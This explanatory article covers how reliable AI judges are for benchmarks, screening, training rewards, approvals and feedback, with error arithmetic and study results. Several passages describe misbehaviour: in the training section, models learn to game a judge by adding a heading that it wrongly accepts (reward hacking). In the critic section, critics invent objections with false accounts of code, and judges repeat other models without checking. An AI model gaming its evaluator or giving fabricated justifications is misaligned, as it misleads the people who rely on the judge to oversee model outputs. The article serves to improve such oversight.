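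MagicSchool's system stores the judges' reasons but doesn't use them to decide what to flag. This works as long as the analysts examine the output itself. An analyst who checks only the stated reason could dismiss a real failure, just as a reader might accept the seven-step proof after finding nothing wrong with step 4. Analysts don't see most of the outputs that pass, so a developer should also have people read a random sample of them.

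### Training, approvals and feedback

Training, like a benchmark, uses many verdicts, but it also changes the outputs in response to the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge accepts any advertisement with a heading stating that the ad is within the character limit, like the heading that o3-mini cited. If 5 percent of the bad advertisements have such a heading before training, the judge wrongly accepts that 5 percent. Training rewards the heading, so the model uses it more. Once 80 percent have it, the judge wrongly accepts 80 percent, and the error rate measured before training no longer applies.

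False acceptances do the most damage. As *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* explains, they teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false rejections only withhold a reward from good work. A judge that correctly accepts a final answer can also reward bad reasoning behind it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a model learns to exploit an AI judge less when it debates a second model during training. But the study measured only whether final answers were right, so it can't show whether the reasoning behind them was sound.

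Someone who has to approve a single piece of work, such as a proof before publication or a program before release, can't rely on mistakes canceling out. In the tests by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9 percent of valid proofs and 26.7 percent of invalid ones. If half of all proofs are invalid, the share of accepted proofs that are invalid is

0.267 / (0.267 + 0.789) ≈ 25 percent

For Claude Opus 4.8, which rejects less often, the figure is 39 percent. An acceptance may also come without reasons a reader could check. If it comes with reasons that prove false, the reader learns little from the verdict beyond the base rate.

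Wrong reasons matter most in feedback, because the reader acts on the reasons as well as the verdict. An author who follows the false complaint about step 4 makes the seven-step proof longer without closing its gap. *RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying a judge's scores to evidence that people can audit, which would at least let an author check a complaint before acting on it.

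Imperfect feedback can still be useful if something checks the work again after each revision. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, looked for errors in its solutions, and revised them. With the best checking method, its score rose from 13 to 22 points out of 42. However, its score on one problem fell from 6 to 4, and on another set of problems the model spoiled some correct solutions. A developer who keeps the earlier versions can undo such damage.

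### Running the judge several times

For training and approvals, a common safeguard is to run the judge several times and accept the work only if every run accepts it. If each run catches half of all flaws and the runs are independent, eight runs catch

1 − 0.5⁸ ≈ 99.6 percent

Each run is also another chance to reject good work. If one run wrongly rejects 5 percent of it, eight independent runs wrongly reject

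1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34 percent

But runs of the same judge are far from independent. The table compares the results of Kong and colleagues' eight-run rule with those expected from independent runs.

| | One run | Eight independent runs | Eight runs, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid proofs rejected | 77.0% | Over 99.9% | 85.0% |
| Valid proofs accepted | 81.4% | 19% | 79.4% |

Repetition did much less good than the simple calculation predicts, and also much less harm. A likely explanation is that some flaws are easy for a judge to see and others are hard. Suppose it catches half of all flaws 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. One run still catches 50 percent on average, but eight runs catch only

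0.5 × (1 − 0.1⁸) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9⁸) ≈ 78 percent

A majority vote catches fewer hard flaws than rejecting an output whenever any run flags one. If each of seven independent runs has a 30 percent chance of detecting a flaw, at least one will detect it 92 percent of the time, but a majority will do so only 13 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues found that majority voting hardly improved proof checking, but that rejecting a proof if any run flagged a flaw did improve it.

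Their best method also changes the text checked in each run. It first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With up to seven checks per proof, GPT-5 mini rejected 84 percent of the invalid proofs, compared with about 68 percent with a single check. The share of valid proofs it accepted fell from 92 to 86 percent.

Some of that apparent harm came from mistakes in the answer key. The researchers read a sample of the proofs that the method had rejected but the key marked as valid. In 9 of 20 rejections, GPT-5 had found a critical error that the people who made the key had missed. In another 9 it had found a minor error, and only 2 rejections made no sense. For the much smaller Qwen3 30B, 18 of 20 made no sense. The harm from this rule therefore depends heavily on the judge, and a developer can estimate it only by reading the reasons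 for a sample of rejections. The sample is small, and the researchers were checking their own method, but the difference between the two models is very large.

MagicSchool's rule works in the opposite direction, because it flags an output only if all runs fail it. This reduces false alarms and misses more failures. If each of five independent runs caught 90 percent of failures, all five would agree on only

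0.9⁵ ≈ 59 percent

of them. For three kinds of failure, the team tried three runs without changing anything else, and the number of flags fell by about 40 percent. Nearly all of the flags in the first audit were false, so if the runs had been independent, almost every flag should have disappeared. Most of the judge's false alarms evidently came back each time.

### Using different judges

Judges built on different models should share fewer mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,458 human-labeled cases. In each case, a judge decided whether a research report or a record of a coding session met one criterion. One criterion was that an assistant must not reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to show a user a secret key, but its refusal mentioned the hidden rule against revealing secrets. The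 judge passed it because it had protected the key, which was true but irrelevant to the criterion.

The three leading judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. On average, the errors of any two of them overlapped by 16.1 percent for research reports and 20.6 percent for coding. Peng and colleagues call this surprisingly low, but it is still more than chance would produce. Take the overlap to be the errors that both judges made as a share of the errors that either made. If two judges make equally many errors, the share of one judge's errors that the other repeats is then

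research reports: 2 × 0.161 / (1 + 0.161) ≈ 28 percent

coding: 2 × 0.206 / (1 + 0.206) ≈ 34 percent

The judges were wrong about 7 percent of the time on research reports and 13 percent on coding. If their errors were independent, the second judge would repeat only about 7 percent of the first one's mistakes on research reports and 13 percent on coding. Both judges would be wrong together on roughly 2 percent of the research cases, compared with 0.5 percent if their errors were independent. A second judge would still expose about two-thirds to three-quarters of the first one's mistakes, but someone would then have to settle the disagreements.

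Which judges a developer combines also matters. On coding, GPT-5.4 was strict and sometimes treated optional steps as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. Two lenient judges may accept the same bad work. When Peng and colleagues took a majority vote over repeated runs of one judge, the benefit leveled off after three to five runs, because more votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

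Other studies differ on how much mixed panels help. In *LiveK12Bench* (2026), a panel of different models looked for errors in the working of school science and mathematics problems. The panel matched human experts 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 82.0 percent for GPT-5 alone. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that AI judges agreed with one another more than with the human graders on all seven sets of graded work. On one set, the median score of three judges was 13 to 16 percentage points less accurate than the best single judge. The judges on a panel can therefore all be confidently wrong at once, and only human labels can reveal it.

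### Adding a critic

A second model can argue instead of voting. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this with programming problems and visual puzzles. It compared a judge that saw only a defense of the answer with one that also saw the response of a critic, which was free to agree.

In three of the five combinations of models, the critic cut false acceptances by 7 to 10 percent of all cases. In the other two, it made no clear difference. It helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of repeating them. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first message rarely improved the verdicts.

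Critics also invent objections. They objected to a correct answer in 0.8 to 1.7 percent of all cases on the puzzles and in 3.0 to 10.7 percent on the programming problems. The highest figure comes from a small model that objected to about one in six correct programs. Most of the invented objections to programs included a false step-by-step account of the code's behavior, which can persuade a judge that doesn't run the code. False claims about a puzzle are easier to check because the puzzle comes with examples.

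Adding a critic can even make the judge do less checking of its own. When the judge gpt-oss-20b saw only the defense, it did some checking for 82 percent of its correct verdicts. When it also saw a critic's argument, this fell to 31 percent, and in many of the remaining cases it repeated what the other models had said. Its accuracy barely changed, so someone who looked only at the verdicts wouldn't have noticed. In the weakest combination, the judge hadn't done the work to justify between 30 and 75 percent of its correct rejections. Another model, Claude Opus, made these classifications and no person checked them, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

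Before relying on a critic, a developer should test both the critic and the judge on labeled examples and read some of the judge's reasons to see whether it checks anything.

### Long lists of rules

A judge can also go wrong because it has too much to check at once. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, November 2026) showed that judges given a long list of rules often miss violations that they catch when given only the relevant rule.

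In one case, a parent asks whether a 10-year-old can take melatonin to sleep. The AI reply calls it generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks, but doesn't encourage the parent to contact a medical professional. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged this a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, such as medical advice. When it saw the same rule in a list of 57, it found no major violations. In another case, a reply urged a user who had been drinking to take the wheel from a drunker friend. Under a single rule, the reply was judged to encourage something illegal, but when given the full list, gpt-oss-120b described it as encouraging safe behavior.

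The judges were almost always more lenient with the longer list, and every model the researchers tested became less consistent as the list grew. Training the judge and making the rules clearer helped, but telling the judge to reason in a structured way didn't reliably do so.

Peng and colleagues found a similar problem with far fewer rules. Every judge they tested on coding sessions became less accurate, often by more than 10 percentage points, when it had to check four or five criteria at once. MagicSchool had the opposite problem with five judges that checked long lists of instructions. Those judges flagged 2 to 21 percent of the test cases, compared with a median of 0.04 percent for the judges the company put into use. The team concluded that it should build a separate judge for each important instruction.

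Checking one rule at a time has its own cost. If a judge raises a false alarm on 1 percent of good outputs for each rule, then with 57 independent rules it will reject

1 − 0.99⁵⁷ ≈ 44 percent

of good outputs. It also needs 57 runs instead of one. A sensible compromise is to check the most serious rules separately and accept more errors on the rest.

### Checks that don't depend on the judge

Some checks make the judge's reasons unnecessary. A program can count the characters in an advertisement to determine whether it meets a character limit. Running code on test inputs shows whether it gives the right outputs.

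Such checks can also turn a doubtful reason into good evidence. If a judge claims that a program is wrong, a developer can require the judge to supply an input that makes it fail, then run the program on that input. A failure proves the complaint right, no matter why the judge made it. If the program passes, that complaint was wrong, but the program may still have bugs.

Tests can be wrong too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* studied debates about programs, where a model's argument revealed that some tests in BigCodeBench, a popular programming benchmark, didn't match the task descriptions. The paper corrected the benchmark as a result.

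A formal proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from precise logical rules. If someone translated the seven-step proof into Lean, the checker would accept the division in step 4, given that x is positive, but reject the inference from a zero derivative to a minimum in step 7. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original, because a correct formal proof that the derivative is zero at x = 1, for example, would not show what the sum's smallest value is.

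Translation can also take a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues describe a 2025 system that needed hundreds of model calls and millions of tokens to solve an average problem from the Putnam competition for university students, though the amount needed may have fallen since. A bigger limit is that no program can decide whether an advertisement is persuasive or a story is moving, so people still have to rely on human or AI judges for such work.

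The table matches each use with the failures it can tolerate and the safeguards it needs.

| Use | Failures it can tolerate | Safeguards it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for one model | Wrong reasons, and wrong verdicts at a known rate | Human labels for a few hundred answers, and the correction formula |
| Comparison of several models | The same, if the error rates are known for each model | Separate labels for each model's answers |
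| Screening for human review | Wrong reasons and some false alarms | Reviewers who read the output itself, a test set of severe failures, and a random sample of passed work |
| Training reward | Some false rejections | Mechanical checks where possible, rewards for sound reasons, and new measurements of false acceptance as the model changes |
| Approval of one important piece of work | False rejections, if there is time to look again | A mechanical check or a qualified person, after several different judges have all accepted the work |
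| Feedback that someone will act on | Minor omissions | Evidence for each complaint, such as an input that makes the program fail, and a new check after each revision |
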